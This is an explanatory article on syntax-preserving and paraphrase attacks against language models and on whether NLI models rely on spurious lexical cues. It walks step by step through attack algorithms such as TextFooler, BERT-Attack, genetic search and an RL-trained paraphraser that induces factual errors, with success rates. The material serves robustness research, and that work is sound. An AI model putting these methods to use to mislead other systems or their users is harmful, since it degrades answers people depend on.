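# Syntax-preserving adversarial text perturbations and whether language models rely on spurious lexical correlations

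## What is a spurious lexical correlation, and how does altering a text reveal it?

An adversarial text perturbation is a deliberate change to a text, sometimes to a single word, that tests whether a language model's answer depends on the text's meaning. A syntax-preserving perturbation replaces words but keeps the sentence's sequence of parts of speech or its grammatical structure, so a noun replaces a noun. Researchers use these changes, along with rewordings and reorderings, because a model can score well on a test of understanding by reacting to words that merely tend to accompany the right answer. In one widely used test, the word "never" appears unusually often in pairs of sentences that contradict each other, so a model that answers "contradiction" whenever that word appears will often be right without comparing the two sentences.

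Much of this research uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). If the premise is true, an entailed hypothesis must also be true, a contradicted one must be false, and a neutral one could be either.

### The datasets and the models

Two large datasets supply most of the sentence pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built one of them, the Stanford corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs and is described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowdworkers the captions of photographs, without the photographs, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true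 caption and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. Four other workers then judged about a tenth of the pairs, and any label that at least three of the five people chose became the official answer. All five agreed on only 58% of these pairs, so the official answers are somewhat uncertain.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built the multi-genre corpus MNLI in much the same way. The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, government documents and fiction.

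A worker who needs a false sentence can easily write one by negating the premise. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) trace part of the link between negation words and contradiction to this habit. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that the link is absent from text people write under more natural conditions.

The models come in two kinds. A fine-tuned encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, is pretrained on text and then trained on labelled examples of one task. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained their network on unlabelled text, using the words on both sides of each position, and could then adapt it to a task by adding a single output layer. For MNLI, the adaptation uses 392,702 labelled training pairs, and the model outputs one of the three labels.

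A large language model usually gets the task only as a written prompt. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 this way, giving it instructions and any examples as text without changing its weights. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested both kinds of model on the same NLI data. Its prompts ended with a line such as "Answer with one word: entailment, neutral, or contradiction", and for the open models, the answer was whichever of the three words the model rated most probable.

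Encoders are still in use. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares BERT and related encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at sorting text into fixed categories, and finds the encoders at least as accurate, faster and much cheaper. For the study of cues, though, an important difference is what the models were trained on. An encoder has been trained on pairs from the same crowdsourcing effort that produced the test. A prompted model may not have been, although its pretraining text may contain the benchmark.

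### Correlations in data and shortcuts in models

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the text and the label that exists in the data but is not part of the task. Counting is enough to find candidates. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the odds of an MNLI pair being a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) does a similar count for shared words. Among MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, the hypothesis follows from the premise in 2,158 and does not in 261. Both are examples of a lexical cue, which is a word, or an overlap of words between two texts, that predicts the label without determining it.

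A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model uses to reach its answers. The correlation exists in the data whether or not a model uses it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction, and Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe "shortcut opportunities" in a dataset, which a model may or may not use. Confusing the two leads to bad inferences. Ravuru and Srivastava point out, for example, that the odds ratio for "never" does not by itself show whether a BERT model trained on MNLI relies on the word.

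It can be hard to decide whether a feature is "no part of the task". *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the example of bird photographs, where water in the background is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its body but relevant if the task is to classify it by its habitat. The decision is harder in language, because cue words usually carry meaning that a competent reader needs. Joshi and colleagues contrast a director's name in a film review, which can be replaced without changing the verdict, with "not" in the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". A reader needs the "not" to tell whether that hypothesis contradicts its premise.

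They make the contrast exact with two quantities borrowed from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed, among texts that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the feature in would produce the label, among texts that have neither.

They define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. The director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. Negation and word overlap score high on necessity but low on sufficiency. For example, replacing a shared word at random will usually break an entailment, but many sentence pairs share all their words without any entailment. A good model should therefore take most of the cues in this literature into account. It goes wrong when it predicts the label from the cue alone and ignores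 the rest of the sentence.

Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and a label be treated as spurious, which would avoid these judgements. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tested the idea on a toy grammar of restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza, "pizza" will correlate with praise, although changing the dish doesn't change the sentiment. If writers of good and bad reviews alike use negation exactly half the time ("isn't disappointing", "isn't delicious"), neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment on its own, yet changing either one reverses it. Single-word correlations therefore don't reliably show which words the sentiment depends on. Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the language and the task has to decide which correlations are a threat. That seems right, and it means that every experiment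 on shortcuts depends on such a decision.

### Why an ordinary test misses shortcuts

Models are usually tested in-distribution, on examples that come from the same source and process as the training examples, typically through a random split. Geirhos and colleagues show the weakness of this with pictures of stars and moons. In their training set, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could separate them by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work equally well on new pictures of the same kind, so the score cannot show which one the network has learned. An out-of-distribution test, whose examples differ systematically from the training data, can help distinguish them. For example, a network that relies on position will misclassify a star placed where the moons used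 to be.

Five of MNLI's ten genres appear only in the development and test data, so researchers can score a model on "mismatched" text. The premises change genre, but crowdworkers still write the hypotheses to similar instructions. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the shortage of examples that contradict the overlap rule comes from crowdsourcing, whatever the genre. If so, a model could rely on the same shortcut in the mismatched genres without scoring lower.

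It is hard to tell what lies outside a large language model's training distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typos, so any typo is new to the model. No one can do this with a commercial model, but researchers can edit a text and compare the model's answers to the original and the edited copy, knowing exactly what differs between the two texts.

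### Two kinds of edit and two ways to fail

A label-preserving edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the model's answer should stay the same. If a small edit changes the correct answer, it is label-changing, and the model's answer should change too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built both kinds of edit into a testing kit modelled on software engineering. Swapping one city for another in a complaint to an airline should not alter the sentiment a model assigns. Swapping "England" for "Turkey" in only one of two questions about England's population should stop a model from marking them as duplicates.

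Write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to a text *x*, and *x′* for the edited text. If the model was right to begin with, there are two ways to go wrong:

- After a label-preserving edit, *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) is a failure. The model is too sensitive.
- After a label-changing edit, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) is a failure. The model is not sensitive enough.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, call these faults oversensitivity and overstability. A system is overly stable if it treats "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as answering a question about where Tesla moved in 1880. They also explain that text is harder to work with than images because a single new word can change the meaning of a sentence, while a little noise cannot change what a photograph shows.

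Other papers use the word "sensitivity" in different ways. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* uses "sensitivity test" for a label-changing edit, which a model should be sensitive to, so the test catches models that react too little. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) use "sensitivity-based adversarial example" for an input that exploits a model's excessive sensitivity.

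A serious test needs both label-preserving and label-changing edits, because a model that always answers "entailment" passes every label-preserving test, and a model that switches its answer whenever the wording changes does well on many label-changing ones. Label-changing edits are better, however, for catching a particular shortcut. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) ask dataset makers to make small edits by hand to their own test items, changing the right answer but keeping any accidental word patterns. A model that relies only on those patterns will give the same answer before and after the edit, so one of those answers must be wrong.

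### One sentence pair, four edits

The premise "The doctor thanked the lawyer after the trial" entails the hypothesis "The doctor thanked the lawyer". Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap also gives the right answer, and we cannot detect that reliance from the unedited pair. Four edits of the hypothesis separate word overlap from entailment to different degrees.

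| Edited hypothesis | What changed | Words also in the premise | Right answer | Answer from word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician thanked the attorney | synonyms, same syntax | 3 of 5 | entailment | probably not entailment |
| The lawyer was thanked by the doctor | paraphrase, new syntax | 5 of 7 | entailment | probably entailment |
| The lawyer thanked the doctor | same words, new order | 5 of 5 | neutral | entailment |
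| The doctor sued the lawyer | one verb, same syntax | 4 of 5 | neutral | probably entailment |

The synonym swap is a label-preserving edit, at least if "doctor" means a medical doctor. It removes both shared nouns, so a model that counts matching words has much less basis for answering "entailment". A wrong answer shows that the model is oversensitive to wording, but it does not quite prove reliance on overlap, because a model that had never learned that an attorney is a lawyer would make the same mistake.

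The passive sentence also preserves the label, but a model can answer correctly from word overlap, without working out who thanked whom, because all the content words are still present and only "was" and "by" are new. A wrong answer would point to a different weakness, a dependence on the form or order of the sentence. Attack algorithms search for such rewordings automatically. A paraphrase attack is a rewording that keeps the meaning, often with a new sentence structure, and is chosen because it changes the model's answer.

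Reordering the words gives the cleanest test of the four. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and the sequence of parts of speech is unchanged, but the premise does not establish that the lawyer thanked anybody. Strictly, the answer is neutral. A reader might lean towards contradiction, taking the premise to hint that the thanks went only one way, and McCoy and colleagues found enough doubtful cases like this that they merged neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment". They used such swaps in a challenge set, a test set written so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that answers "entailment" here has failed to use the one thing that changed, which is who did what to whom.

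With "sued", four of the five words still match, so a model that relies on word overlap will probably still answer "entailment". That answer would show that the model gave the verb too little weight. A doctor can both thank and sue the same lawyer, which makes the pair neutral, but an annotator who assumes that both sentences describe a single event might choose contradiction. Bowman and colleagues discuss the same problem with a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat. No reading makes the doctor and lawyer pair an entailment, so the edit can still reveal reliance on overlap. However, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model compared the two sentences, because the edit also introduced a new word. If "sued" happened to be rare in the entailment pairs of the training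 data, a model could reject entailment because of that word alone, without using the premise.

A single pair is weak evidence, so researchers look for a pattern across thousands of them. They want to know whether models use such cues and whether training on altered examples stops them. For both questions, failures are easier to interpret than successes. Gardner and colleagues stress that edited examples can reveal a wrong rule but cannot confirm a right one, since nobody can test every sentence near the original. This caution matters most for training, because the altered examples may contain new cues. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* warns that people who rewrite NLI pairs to avoid negation may fall into some other habit that a model can learn instead.

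## How do attacks alter a sentence while keeping its grammar or its meaning?

Editing sentences by hand gives clean comparisons but not many of them. Attack algorithms automate the work by treating it as a search. They start from a text that a model classifies correctly and look for an edited version that gets a different label, without straying too far from the original. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state the goal as two conditions:

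*f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and Sim(*x′*, *x*) ≥ *ε*

As before, *x′* is the edited version of the text *x*. Sim measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and *ε* is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. Many attacks also require each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one, or limit the share of words that may change. None of these conditions involves the correct answer, so the method depends on the attacker's assumption that a text similar enough to the original has the same correct answer.

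An attack can't try every version of a sentence, because a ten-word sentence with 50 possible replacements for each word has 51¹⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁷. Attacks on images can use the gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. A word can't be changed slightly in that way, so most text attacks replace whole words and check the model's output after each attempt.

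These attacks usually need only black-box access. The attacker can submit texts and see the model's predicted labels and confidence scores, but knows nothing about its architecture, weights or training data. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) handles a stricter case, in which the model returns only a label. Its attack replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, restores the original words one at a time as long as the label stays wrong, and then refines the result.

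The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a version that the model gets wrong. If accuracy is *A* before the attack and *A′* after it, the rate is (*A* − *A′*)/*A*. Jin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of InferSent, an older model, from 84.3% to 3.5% on SNLI, a success rate of 95.8%. The rate depends heavily on how much the attack may change, since a search that may change 40% of the words will succeed more often than one that may change 20%. It also doesn't measure the quality of the edits, which is why *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls it "fundamentally flawed".

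### TextFooler

The attack of Jin and colleagues, TextFooler, became a standard point of comparison. It works as follows:

1. **Rank the words.** Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in confidence in the new label. Then strike very common words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.
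2. **List synonyms.** Take the highest-ranked word and find up to 50 words with similar vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. TextFooler requires a similarity above 0.7. Its vectors come from a method that pulls synonyms together, because ordinary vectors also place opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" close to each other.
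3. **Check the part of speech.** Keep only the candidates that an automatic tagger puts in the same class as the original word.
4. **Check the sentence.** Insert each candidate and compare whole sentences with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a single vector. Drop candidates whose similarity falls below *ε*.
5. **Substitute.** Query the model with every remaining candidate. If any of them changes the label, keep the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the model's confidence most, and go back to step 2 with the next word in the ranking.

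In the published pseudocode, step 4 compares each new version with the previous one, so small shifts can add up over several replacements. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) always compares with the original text instead.

In 2019, when BERT was among the best models available, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, or about 13 words in a review of average length. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%, with 18.5% of the words changed. Much of the drop came from the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still got 59.2% of the SNLI pairs right.

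So BERT's answers depended on a few words in each sentence. An SNLI hypothesis has about eight words, and a careful reader's answer may also depend on two or three of them, so this dependence isn't a fault in itself. The possible fault is that BERT's answers changed when a synonym replaced a word.

### A worked example

In this example, all numbers are invented and *ε* is 0.80. The premise is again "The doctor thanked the lawyer after the trial" and the hypothesis is "The doctor thanked the lawyer". A model answers "entailment" with a confidence of 0.94. Deleting "lawyer" from the hypothesis lowers this to 0.52, deleting "doctor" to 0.71 and deleting "thanked" to 0.80. The importance scores are the drops in confidence, 0.42, 0.23 and 0.14, so the attack begins with "lawyer".

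| Candidate for "lawyer" | Word similarity | Part of speech | Sentence similarity | Confidence in entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attorney | 0.86 | noun | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| solicitor | 0.78 | noun | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| litigator | 0.73 | noun | 0.76, rejected | |
| legal | 0.72 | adjective, rejected | | |
| judge | 0.55, rejected | | | |

Neither of the two surviving candidates changes the answer, so the attack keeps "solicitor", which lowered entailment more, and moves on to "doctor". Two replacements pass the checks. "The medic thanked the solicitor" lowers entailment to 0.41 and raises neutral to 0.55, while "The physician thanked the solicitor" gives 0.47 and 0.49. Both change the answer, so the attack chooses "physician", which is closer to the original, and stops. It has replaced two of the five words and used ten queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and four for the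 candidates.

This attack succeeds by the formal definition, but "neutral" is a defensible answer because a solicitor is only one kind of lawyer, and the premise doesn't establish that the lawyer was a solicitor. "Attorney" would have been a better synonym, but until the label changes, the algorithm picks the word that most lowers the model's confidence in the original label, not the one closest in meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) keeps TextFooler's search but tightens both similarity thresholds to reduce such changes in meaning.

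Even a sound edit may leave the cause of the error unclear. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the premise is "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball". BERT labelled the hypothesis "The child is at the beach" as neutral, but labelled "The youngster is at the shore" as entailed. The edit removed two words shared with the premise, so it should have made a model relying on word overlap less likely to predict entailment, yet BERT switched to that label. The changed label shows that BERT is oversensitive to wording, but some feature of the new words other than overlap must have caused it.

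Jin and colleagues also tested the edited texts on models other than the one they had attacked. On SNLI hypotheses that fooled BERT, InferSent's accuracy was 58.2% and ESIM's was 54.6%. On IMDB reviews that fooled BERT, two older classifiers were about 85% accurate. The attack might have transferred better on SNLI because models trained on the same pairs learn the same cues. More of the SNLI edits might also have changed the correct answer, in which case a model that gives the new correct answer is marked wrong.

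### Genetic search and BERT-Attack

TextFooler never goes back to a word it has replaced. The earlier *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) avoids that limitation with a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. The algorithm starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one word replaced, and scores each copy by the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong label. The best copy survives unchanged into the next generation. To fill the other places, the algorithm draws pairs of parents, favouring high scorers, and builds each child by taking each word at random from one of the two parents. It then replaces one more word in the child. The search runs for up to 20 generations.

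For each replacement, the algorithm considers up to eight near neighbours of a word, keeps the four that a language model ranks as most plausible in context, and chooses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. There is no part-of-speech check, so grammaticality depends on the language model's ranking. On IMDB, with at most 20% of the words changed, the attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews that the target model had classified correctly. Using the same replacement procedure on one word after another, without a population of candidate sentences, succeeded on 52%. On SNLI, the attack could change at most 25% of the words in each hypothesis, which averaged nine words, and it succeeded 70% of the time.

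The targets were weaker than BERT. The SNLI model added up the vectors of the words in each sentence, so it had no information about word order. In one case, its answer changed from entailment to contradiction when "racer" replaced "runner" in the hypothesis but not in the premise. With a model of this kind, the answer almost certainly came from the choice of words, because the model had no other information to use.

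*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces the synonym list with a second copy of BERT. BERT learned to fill in missing words during pretraining, so it can propose words that fit a context. The attack first ranks the words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It then gives the second BERT the complete sentence and takes the most probable words at each position. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible at this stage because, if "cat" were missing from "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Antonyms also fit, so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to remove them.

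Li and colleagues compared the three attacks on fine-tuned BERT models. For SNLI, the figures are for attacks that edit only the hypothesis.

| Attack | IMDB accuracy | Words changed | Queries | SNLI accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | | | 89.4% | | |
| Genetic search | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 14.7% | 20.8% | 613 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
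| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |

The genetic search's IMDB figures come from only 50 reviews. BERT-Attack changed the fewest words and needed the fewest queries, but TextFooler lowered accuracy more on SNLI hypotheses. Li and colleagues expected BERT-Attack to struggle with very short texts, which offer little context for choosing a word. Attacking an IMDB review took 16 seconds with BERT-Attack, 42 seconds with TextFooler and 43 minutes with the genetic search. Genetic search is still used, for example in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

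A word can fit the context without being a synonym of the word it replaces. In one of BERT-Attack's successes on MNLI, the premise "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies", which is grammatical and natural but makes a different claim. The hypothesis was that all of the rooms had balconies, and BERT's answer changed from contradiction to neutral.

### Keeping the parse tree intact

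A part-of-speech check does not guarantee that an attack preserves a sentence's structure. "She ate pasta with cheese" and "She ate pasta with friends" have the same sequence of parts of speech, but "with cheese" describes the pasta and "with friends" describes the eating. A dependency tree, one kind of parse tree, shows this difference by linking each word to the word it depends on.

*Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2023) checks how much word substitutions change a sentence's whole syntax tree. The procedure generates a batch of candidates by replacing one to three randomly chosen words with synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary of related words. An automatic parser then builds each candidate's tree. The procedure searches for the candidate that changes the most words while changing the tree the least, measured by the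 number of nodes that must be added or deleted to turn one tree into the other. It is not designed to preserve meaning.

This suited their question of whether models represent grammar in a way that stays the same when the words change. To find out, they used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal representations to test whether a piece of information can be read from them. The probes had four tasks: to reconstruct the sentence's syntax tree, to name each word's part of speech, to find the root of the tree (usually the main verb) and to estimate the tree's depth. They trained probes on BERT and RoBERTa, and on GloVe and Word2Vec, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector whatever its context. For each test sentence, they made several edited versions and recorded the one that lowered the probe's performance most.

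Changing two words lowered accuracy at finding the root by 44 to 61 percentage points. BERT and RoBERTa were no more robust on this task than the older vectors, although they were more robust at identifying parts of speech. The representations changed little, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 or higher between the original and edited sentences. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the syntactic structure in these models is brittle.

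Some of their examples weaken that conclusion. One edit changed "Drs. Ali work wonders" to "Drs. Ali oeuvre wonders", replacing the verb with a noun, so a probe that fails to recover the original tree has hardly made a mistake. A search for the most damaging edit will tend to find cases like this. Another edit changed "A windpipe cell already knows it's a windpipe cell" to "A trachea cubicle already knows it's a windpipe cubicle", which is bizarre but grammatical and has the same tree.

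A comparison in the same paper suggests that odd vocabulary matters more than broken grammar. When GPT-2, an early language model, chose the new words without regard to structure, the edits disrupted the trees far more, yet root accuracy for BERT's final layer fell by 55 points, compared with 50 for the structure-preserving edits. The scores may by then have been too close to chance to fall much further. The probes, which had roughly ten million parameters each, could also have skewed the results by learning to associate particular words with particular grammatical roles. The experiment does support the narrower claim that what these probes detect as grammar in the models depends a good deal on the individual words.

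### Paraphrases with a chosen structure

Replacing words keeps their order, but a paraphrase attack can also rearrange the sentence, for example from active to passive. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to turn a sentence into a paraphrase with a specified structure.

The training data came from back-translation. When a machine translates the Czech version of an English sentence back into English, the result is usually a paraphrase of the original. Iyyer and colleagues parsed both sentences of each pair in an existing corpus of more than 50 million such pairs, then trained the network to produce the second sentence from the first sentence and the second one's parse. The network thus learned to use the parse to determine the form of its output.

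The user supplies only a template, the top two levels of the parse tree, because writing out a full parse for every paraphrase would be tedious. For "She drove home", the template is a sentence made up of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full parse suited to the input. About half of the paraphrases matched the template exactly.

The attack rewrites each text with ten randomly chosen templates, discards paraphrases that score too low on similarity to the original, and runs the classifier on the rest. An example counts as broken if the classifier was right about the original and wrong about at least one paraphrase. For example, a sentiment classifier was right about "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" but wrong about "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Against a pre-BERT network, the attack broke 41.8% of examples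 in a set of film-review sentences and 33.8% in SICK, a set of short sentence pairs for entailment. When crowdworkers labelled samples of the successful paraphrases, about 77% kept the original label.

Back-translation with no control over sentence structure caused the classifier to fail on about 20% of the examples in each set. It mostly swaps words and keeps their order, so changes in wording alone were enough to cause these failures. The higher figures for controlled paraphrases suggest that the classifier also depends on familiar sentence structure. They don't measure this dependence exactly, because the controlled paraphrases also changed some words.

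### From single failures to rules

A broken example shows that a model failed once. To learn which cue it was using, one needs a pattern, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, developed a way to extract one. They also start with back-translation, through Portuguese and French, which gives a probability *P*(*x′*|*x*) that the original *x* comes back as *x′*. A sentence with many good paraphrases divides this probability among them, so the raw values are not comparable between sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

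*S*(*x*, *x′*) = min(1, *P*(*x′*|*x*) / *P*(*x*|*x*))

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if its similarity score *S* exceeds a threshold set using crowdworkers' judgements. If an equivalent paraphrase changes the model's answer, the method turns the edit into candidate rules of varying generality. For example, changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" yields the rules "What → Which", "What color → Which color" and "What + noun → Which + noun". A filter then drops any rule that preserves the meaning in less than 90% of its uses. "What → Which" fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?".

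Many of the remaining rules overlap, and thousands of rules are too many for a person to review, so the method selects a small set that breaks as many different texts as possible. Each text counts once, under the rule that changes it with the highest *S*, so a rule adds nothing if equally good rules already cover all the texts it breaks. Choosing the rule that adds the most at each step guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total. Finally, a person reads the selected rules and rejects the bad ones. This step is necessary because experts accepted about 17 of 20 rules for sentiment analysis but fewer than 9 of 20 for questions about images.

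One rule, which adds a second question mark, changed 3% of a reading-comprehension model's correct answers to wrong ones. Asked how long the Rhine is, the model answered "1,230 km", but with two question marks it answered "more than 1,050,000". Another rule, which changes "What" to "Which" before a noun, made 3.9% of correct answers wrong for a model that answers questions about images, because none of its training questions began with "Which".

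The sentiment rules come closest to showing that a model relies on a lexical cue. Replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2% of the correct predictions, and in all the published examples the prediction went from negative to positive, as it did for "Yeah, the film pretty much sucked". Replacing "film" with "movie" changed 1%, and in those examples the prediction went from positive to negative. The edits preserve both grammar and meaning, and their effects would be expected if "film" had been more common in favourable training reviews. The classifier used only single words and adjacent pairs, so such a correlation could easily affect its answers. Counting the words in the training data would show whether the correlation existed. Retraining on the rules' output removed most of the errors that these rules caused.

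### Training a model to find the rewordings

Unlike these two paraphrase generators, *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the target model's mistakes as a training signal. It takes a factual question that a large language model answered correctly and looks for a rewording that has the same correct answer but that the model gets wrong.

The paraphraser is a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training has two stages:

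- In the first stage, a paraphrase earns one point if another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges that it asks the same question. It earns up to one more for differing from the other paraphrases in its group. Without this bonus, the model could score well by copying the question almost word for word.
- In the second stage, a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B answers the paraphrased question. The paraphrase earns one extra point if the answer is partly wrong and two if it is completely wrong. If the answer is still correct, the paraphrase earns nothing at all.

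A paraphrase that changes the question's meaning receives no reward in either stage. The order of the stages matters because an untrained paraphraser changes the meaning so often that it would rarely receive a useful signal from the second stage.

Yu and colleagues trained the paraphraser on about 7,000 simple factual questions and then tested it on other models without further training. They report a worst-case error rate, which is an attack success rate with five attempts. It is the share of questions a model first answered correctly for which at least one of five paraphrases both passed the equivalence check and led the model to answer incorrectly. The three columns are sets of factual questions, and the ones in TruthfulQA invite common misconceptions.

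| Model under attack | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.0% | 17.6% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.4% | 60.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 82.2% | 87.0% |

GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, was by far the most robust. With one paraphrase instead of five, its error rate was 6% to 10%. Still, paraphrases from a three-billion-parameter model trained only against a model of its own size caused errors in much larger models.

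Not all of these failures show that rewording made a model miss an answer it knew. DeepSeek-V3 answered only about a third of the original SimpleQuestions and PopQA questions correctly, so some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which a rewording would easily change. PopQA also requires an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer in a different form could count as an error. The equivalence check can also wrongly accept a paraphrase that changes the question, and allowing five attempts makes this more likely. On a sample of 100 questions, human annotators accepted 83% of first paraphrases, while DeepSeek-V3 had accepted 87% on the full set.

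The special training mainly allowed a small model to do what a large one could already do on request. Against the mid-sized Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the trained paraphraser reached a worst-case rate of 85.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, with no training for the purpose, reached 84.5%. DeepSeek-V3 was more effective with a single paraphrase, at 50.8% against 45.5%. Every paraphraser had instructions to go beyond ordinary rewording and use confusing constructions such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic phrasing.

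It is also unclear why some paraphrases cause errors and others do not. Yu and colleagues found that the two groups overlapped heavily in length and in the depth of their dependency trees. The words responsible are clear when an attack uses a rule such as "film → movie", but a learned paraphraser changes many things at once, and Yu and colleagues do not establish which of these changes the models are sensitive to.

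## Do the altered sentences still mean the same?

TextFooler attacked a sentence praising a film's makers, who "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", by changing it to say they deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A BERT model trained on film reviews classified the original as positive and the edited version as negative, so the attack counts as a success. But an attack shows that a model made a mistake only if the correct label stays the same, and a person who saw only the edited version might well call it negative too.

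The example comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, in which Morris, Lifland and colleagues checked whether attacks meet their inventors' standards. Jin and colleagues, for instance, had presented TextFooler as preserving a text's meaning, its grammar and the label people would give it.

### Four requirements

Morris and colleagues sort the requirements into four groups and illustrate each with a failed edit of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

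- The edited text must keep the meaning of the original. "A winter's day" fails.
- It must not introduce grammatical errors. "Shall I compares thee" fails.
- It must overlap with the original, character by character, to some set degree. A version full of digits and stray letters fails.
- It must not make a reader suspect that someone has altered it. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails, because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

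Not every attacker needs all four. A plagiarist who wants to fool a detector needs good grammar, while people who share pirated PDFs know that someone has altered the file and don't care. For a test of spurious cues, meaning matters most, but only because sentences with the same meaning usually have the same correct answer. An exception is the task of telling modern English from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer.

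### Readers' ratings and tighter limits

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the passing score. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic search 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked whether the two texts were "similar", a weaker test because texts that differ by a few words can seem similar even when those words change the meaning. LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic search's. Judges shown a mixture of real and edited film-review sentences classified them correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

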